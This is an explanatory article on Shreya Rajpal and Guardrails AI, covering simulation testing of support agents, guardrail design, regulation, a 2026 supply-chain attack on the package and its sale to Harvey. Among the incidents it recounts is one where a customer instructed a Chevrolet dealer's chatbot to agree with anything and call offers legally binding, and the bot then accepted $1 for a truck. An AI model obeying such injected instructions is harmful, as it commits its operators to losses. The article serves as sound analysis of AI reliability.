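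Nobody can read thousands of conversations, so LLMs do most of the judging, and their judgments need checking too. Rajpal's remedy is to compare them with those of human reviewers and adjust the LLMs until the two agree. The synthetic users are another source of error because they may not behave like real customers, whereas a guardrail checks what a real customer wrote or is about to read.

### The comparison with Waymo

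In an August 2025 launch comment on Product Hunt, Rajpal again compared LLMs to self-driving cars, writing that both face a huge range of possible inputs and high stakes when something fails. She pointed to Waymo, the robotaxi company, which had driven billions of miles in simulation but only about 20 million on real roads.

The real-world figure was out of date. Waymo (2021) had reported more than 20 million autonomous miles four years earlier. Waymo (2026) reported in February that it had driven nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles, and Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) put the total above 200 million in August. Rajpal's main point still holds because simulated miles far outnumber real ones.

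The comparison leaves out that Waymo built its 2021 simulator using those 20 million miles on the road, along with government crash data and studies of how people drive. A company launching its first support agent has no comparable data. It also has no equation for predicting how an anxious customer will describe a missing payment, whereas cars follow well-understood physical laws.

Even for self-driving cars, experts disagree about how far to trust simulation. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), the robotics professor Missy Cummings called it "the ultimate in hubris" to use simulated data both to build a simulator and to validate it. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon asked, "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Waymo replied that its cars had one-tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over 127 million miles. That is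 strong evidence that the cars are safe, but it comes from real roads and doesn't show how much simulation contributed compared with the sensors, the software and years of supervised driving.

The robotaxi developer Waabi tests its simulator more directly, by comparing how its system drives in matching real and simulated situations, and reports a realism score of 99.7%. Its founder, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that developers should have to prove that a simulator is realistic before regulators rely on it.

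### What Nubank's 20-fold speed-up measures

Rajpal and Gupta cited Nubank as evidence that simulation lets a company "ship agents twenty X faster". Most of the speed-up comes from learning sooner whether a change has worked. Changing an agent's prompts or tools takes hours with or without simulation. Testing the change on hand-made examples used to take days. An A/B test, which gives different customers different versions and compares the results, took much longer because few customers fill in feedback forms. Gupta said simulation had cut the cycle from a few weeks to less than a day.

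They didn't define the baseline or say how many releases they had averaged. A reduction from three weeks to one day would be about 20-fold, but other reductions could give the same number. Nubank still runs A/B tests before adopting a change. Simulation lets the team discard weak ideas earlier and run fewer live tests, but it doesn't shorten the final test. Nubank reported that screening 12 variants of open-source models saved six weeks of online experiments. At the time of the talk, it was still running live tests to find out whether the selected models matched the leading commercial ones.

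Nubank also reported that average customer satisfaction rose by 26 points across five agents, and that one agent's score doubled. In one case, the share of requests that customers resolved without human help rose by 4%, though Gupta didn't say whether he meant 4 percentage points. An agent can raise satisfaction by passing more people to human staff, but Gupta said Nubank had avoided that trade-off.

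None of these gains can be credited to simulation alone. Over the same months, Nubank also improved its LLM judges, optimised prompts automatically and reworked its agents, and Gupta credited simulation and better evaluation together. A fair test would give two similar teams the same judges and let only one use simulation. The clearest benefit specific to simulation is smaller. Gupta said it caught a regression in one agent, and a problem in another that could have reduced self-service, before either reached customers.

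### How closely synthetic customers resemble real ones

Rajpal told the Nubank audience that the gains depend on closing the "sim-to-real gap", the difference between an agent's performance with synthetic users and its performance with real ones. To check the gap, Nubank ran the same evaluations on simulated and real conversations and found a "pretty high" correlation, though Gupta gave no figure. Nubank also asked experts to review simulated data, and 80% of their labels marked it as usable. The speakers didn't say how many conversations the experts reviewed or what counted as usable.

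A high correlation could also be partly an artefact of the judges. If an LLM judge overrates politeness, polite agents will score well in both settings, and the scores will agree even though the judge is measuring the wrong thing. Agreement on typical conversations also wouldn't show that simulation reproduces rare ones, which were the main reason for wanting it. An LLM playing an awkward customer may be awkward in ways that are common in its training data, and miss rarer behaviour such as pasting in part of a bank statement and asking about something else.

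Nubank is well placed to run a better test, since it has 135 million customers and regularly runs live experiments. It could record which version of an agent the simulation predicts will win, then count how often that version wins with real customers. It could also check how many of the serious failures customers ran into had already appeared in simulation.

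## What does Rajpal say about business adoption and regulation?

In the 2023 conference talk, Rajpal said that people had taken up generative AI faster than earlier consumer technologies but were less likely to keep using it. She showed graphs of one-month retention, the share of new users still active a month later, for "AI-first" companies and traditional software companies. She attributed the lower retention to applications that worked as prototypes but failed when their developers released them, or as soon as somebody else tried them.

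Rajpal extended the argument to large businesses in the February 2024 keynote. She said AI would have to create about $200 billion of value quickly to justify the industry's spending on graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. She expected the customers to be traditional enterprises such as Walmart and General Motors, which avoid risk and would hold back until somebody could control AI. She therefore considered reliability tools "a very necessary piece of infrastructure".

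### Where the two figures came from

Rajpal credited the retention graphs to an article by the venture capital firm Sequoia. This was almost certainly *Generative AI's Act Two*, from September 2023, which put median one-month retention at about 42% for AI-first apps and 63% for established ones. Sequoia's partners concluded that users did not yet find enough value in the new products. Unreliability could be one reason, but someone who tries a chatbot out of curiosity may leave without seeing it make a mistake. The established apps were also proven successes, so almost any group of new products would have had lower retention.

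Rajpal named no source for the $200 billion, but it matches an estimate that Sequoia's David Cahn published in the same month. Cahn assumed that Nvidia would sell about $50 billion of graphics processors a year and that running them in data centres would cost about the same. If the companies using the chips needed a 50% margin, each year's purchases would have to bring in $200 billion of revenue over the chips' lifetime. This is a break-even calculation and doesn't show whether unreliability kept customers away. Cahn raised the figure to $600 billion in June 2024 because spending on chips had kept growing ahead of revenue.

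### Too little trust or too much?

Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that there would be a "trust deficit" even if agents were perfect, because people are uncomfortable delegating to them. She said checks at each step would give people enough oversight to start. But the host, Nathan Labenz, thought people would hand over the job once a system seemed to work, and that even those assigned to supervise it would get lazy. Rajpal agreed about the laziness, comparing it to drivers who stop watching the road when a car mostly drives itself. She hoped for interfaces that would alert people only when needed, since people learn to ignore constant warnings.

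By March 2025 Rajpal had moved towards Labenz's view. She said agents were useful enough that people adopted them despite problems with trust and reliability, but that unreliability now limited how much value they got. This is a weaker claim than the one in the 2024 keynote, and it changes the case for guardrails from helping to sell AI to cautious companies to catching the mistakes of systems already in use.

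Cautious businesses have since deployed agents. Nubank, the bank that tests its agents on simulated customers, also uses them to serve real customers. Harvey (2026) described its agents as carrying out legal work in many steps over hours or days. Harvey's chief executive, Winston Weinberg, said that every firm asks how it can know what an agent will do before using it on client work. Weinberg was announcing the purchase of a company whose product addresses that question, but his remark fits Rajpal's claim that reliability matters to buyers. It is harder to tell whether such firms adopted agents because the controls had improved, because the models had improved, or because their competitors were adopting them.

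Downloads of Rajpal's own package grew too. TMCnet's *Guardrails AI is Solving the LLM Reliability Problem for AI Developers* (2024), a press release, reported more than 10,000 a month. Harvey's figure for September 2026 was more than 250,000. Automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, so a 25-fold rise in downloads does not mean 25 times as many companies are using it.

### The car, the lawyers and the airline

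Rajpal illustrated the risk to businesses with three incidents. In the keynote, she said a customer had persuaded a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to sell an $80,000 truck for a dollar, and that the chatbot had called the deal "legally binding".

The customer was Chris Bakke, who was testing the chatbot of a dealership in Watsonville, California, in December 2023. Bakke instructed it to agree with anything the customer said and to end every reply by calling it a legally binding offer. It then accepted $1 for a Chevrolet Tahoe and called the deal legally binding, as instructed. The dealership did not sell the car at that price, and no court ruled that it had to. The chatbot failed because Bakke deliberately manipulated it, and a simple rule against agreeing to prices would have prevented this.

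Rajpal also said that courts were fining new lawyers "every day" for citing cases that AI had made up. That was an exaggeration in early 2024, though the problem was real. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in June 2023. They had filed a brief citing decisions that ChatGPT invented, and stood by those decisions after the court questioned whether they existed. The judge saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must check what they file. By late 2025, a public database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed hundreds of court decisions about invented material.

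This example suits Rajpal's method well, because a program can look up a citation in a database of real cases. That lookup would not detect a real case that the brief describes wrongly. The incident is also better evidence for Labenz's worry than for a trust deficit, since the lawyers trusted ChatGPT far too much.

The third example appears in the show notes to *Mitigating AI Risk in Practice with Guardrails AI with Shreya Rajpal* (2025), an episode of ODSC's AiX Podcast. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy, which the chatbot linked to, did not allow this. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. It rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its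 own actions and held the company responsible for everything on its website.

A provenance check, which compares an answer with its source, might have caught the contradiction. But the chatbot may not have been an LLM. Moffatt used it in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the tribunal had no information about how it worked. The ruling is therefore poor evidence of how often LLMs make mistakes, though it is good evidence that a company is responsible for its chatbot's mistakes.

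The direct losses in these cases were small: nothing for the dealer, $5,000 for the lawyers and C$812 for the airline. Bad publicity probably hurt all of them more. These cases don't show how often chatbots fail, which a company would need to know to decide whether one is worth the risk.

### Where a company should put its checks

After the March 2025 talk, the host, Demetrios Brinkmann, asked Rajpal when in a project developers should start thinking about guardrails. She said her opinion had evolved since she launched the package and named two points.

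The first point is when an organisation sets up a central AI platform. Such platforms often include a gateway, a service that passes requests from all the organisation's applications to the models. If the checks sit at the gateway, developers call a guarded model the same way they would call an unguarded one, and no team has to remember to add the basic protections. The second is just before an individual application goes into use, when its developers add checks for its particular job.

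The second layer is needed because a gateway has little information about what each application is for. A rule that masks every name might suit a public chatbot but would ruin a tool that the personnel department uses to write to employees. Rajpal pointed out that even within one company, internal and customer-facing applications have different requirements. A mistake at the gateway also affects every application, so the shared checks should be few and well tested.

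Agents need checks in more places. In Rajpal's example of a customer-support agent, one guardrail classifies the incoming request, another examines the agent's proposed action, and a third examines the response after the action. The second check matters most when an action is hard to undo. If an agent has refunded the wrong person, blocking the message that announces the refund does not recover the money. A gateway that handles only traffic to and from the model may lack the account records needed to judge the refund.

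### What Rajpal has said about regulation

Rajpal has said little in public about regulation, and most of it concerns the rules her customers already face. In the February 2024 keynote, she gave the example of advice on splitting up savings, which she said was risky for a large financial institution but helpful in a small company's app, because small companies typically have no regulatory constraints. The institutions she named included Robinhood, a share-trading company that TMCnet listed as a Guardrails AI customer.

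This is a rough description of the law. In the United States, whether a business counts as an investment adviser depends mainly on whether it is paid to advise people about securities. Being small can change which authority supervises it, but does not by itself exempt it from the rules. The rules mostly impose duties on those who give advice rather than banning it. A start-up whose app recommends particular shares should not assume it is free to do so.

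Rajpal wanted companies to measure how often a chatbot comes close to giving financial advice. A compliance department could use that count to see whether a problem is growing. But a guardrail enforces the company's reading of the rules, which a regulator may not share.

In the March 2025 talk, Rajpal called protecting personal data a "huge blocker" to adoption in regulated industries and suggested masking the data automatically. Guardrails AI's *The Future of AI Reliability Is Open and Collaborative* (2024), a post signed by Rajpal, listed compliance with financial regulations among the uses of shared validators. In both cases, regulation is a requirement that customers must meet and that her product can help them meet.

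Rajpal was a guest on the podcast *Around the Prompt* in November 2024. The episode notes mention the future of AI regulation and a need for benchmarks, but not what she thought regulation should require. The remark about benchmarks may not have been about regulation, since her company published its own benchmark, the Guardrails Index, three months later. Rajpal was also listed as a speaker at a Stanford Law School conference, but Stanford's page has a biography and no record of any remarks.

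Rajpal told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that she preferred developers to decide what counts as correct rather than follow one globally agreed standard. She was comparing her package with Anthropic's constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles. Her comment was about how to design products, though it could easily be mistaken for a position on regulation. None of these statements supports or opposes a particular law.

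### The case for shared, open validators

Rajpal took a position on who should build checks on AI when she launched Guardrails Hub in February 2024, with $7.5 million of seed funding. She said that responsible AI development "must be transparent and involve multiple stakeholders".

Rajpal's practical argument for a shared library was that it saves companies from duplicating work. Thousands of companies want to stop their chatbots from swearing or leaking phone numbers, and she saw little sense in each writing its own check. With a shared library, everyone gets one team's improvements, and developers can read the code before they rely on it. She compared this with what Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, had done for machine learning. The library grew from about 50 validators at launch to more than 65 a year later, some from outside contributors.

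Developers could read the source code, but they needed a key from Guardrails AI to install validators from its private registry, and some validators ran their models on the company's servers. Many users therefore depended on the company.

Installing shared code from the Hub has also carried a security risk. NVD's *CVE-2026-31233 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in the Hub's installer in versions up to 0.6.7. When a developer installed a validator, the installer ran a script named in the validator's listing without checking that it was safe. Anyone able to publish a malicious validator on the Hub could have run code on the computers of people who installed it.

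### The malicious release of May 2026

A separate attack did reach users. On 11 May 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the Guardrails package, 0.10.1, on PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install software. According to Gurucul, a security company citing the project's advisory, the attacker had stolen a Guardrails AI employee's access token for GitHub, the site that hosts the code, and used it to trigger automated processes across Guardrails AI's repositories.

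OSV's *MAL-2026-3607* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, attributes the release to a wider campaign by a group called TeamPCP. The malicious code was a worm that stole credentials from the computer that installed it, then used them to infect every other package those credentials could change.

Security researchers spotted the release within about two hours, and PyPI quarantined the package. In a statement included in the NVD entry on the attack, the maintainers said they had found no evidence of data theft through their own systems. This is limited reassurance, because a credential-stealing program would normally send the stolen data to the attacker. The maintainers told anyone who had installed the version to replace every password and key accessible from that machine. Two days later, they also cancelled all customers' keys for the Hub and for Snowglobe, the company's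 simulation product, according to an advisory from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-security centre.

A stolen token can compromise open or closed code, so the attack does not show that open code is less safe. Openness probably helped with the recovery, because outsiders could inspect the release and users could install the previous version directly from GitHub while PyPI's copy was in quarantine. But it did not protect developers who installed the latest release that evening. Rajpal's argument for explicit checks also applies to the checking software, which is another component that can fail and often handles an organisation's most sensitive text.

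### The end of the Hub and the sale to Harvey

Three months later the company closed the Hub's installation service. Guardrails AI's *Migrating to 0.11.0* set 6 August 2026 as the final date for the private registry and the hosted models. AI Engineer's *Guardrails AI*, a company profile checked at the end of that month, gives 25 August. Neither source links the closure to the attack.

Validators are now ordinary public packages on PyPI, and installing them no longer requires a key from the company. But users have lost the hosted models and must run any model-based validator on their own machines or servers. This could be an obstacle for a small team without a graphics processor, because model-based validators run much more slowly on an ordinary processor.

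On 9 September 2026, Harvey announced that it had bought Guardrails AI. Rajpal, her co-founder Zayd Simjee and their team joined Harvey's product and engineering organisation. Rajpal said the hard part of releasing AI is knowing how it behaves on inputs nobody thought to test, and that this matters most in professional work. "We want to solve this problem where the standard is highest," she said.

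That reason is consistent with what she had said since 2023 about unusual inputs and high-stakes uses, and invented court cases had long been one of her examples. It fits less well with the argument for the Hub, because in 2024 Rajpal wanted developers everywhere to solve the problem together, and her team's job is now to make one company's agents reliable. Harvey may share what the team learns, but it did not promise to in the announcement, nor did it mention the future of the open-source project.

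The code Guardrails AI had already released remains open source. DEV.co, a software directory, listed the main package in July 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, including in commercial products. A new owner cannot revoke the licence for versions already published, and other developers could continue the project under a different name. The licence does not oblige Harvey to fix bugs or to retrain the validators' models as new kinds of attack appear.
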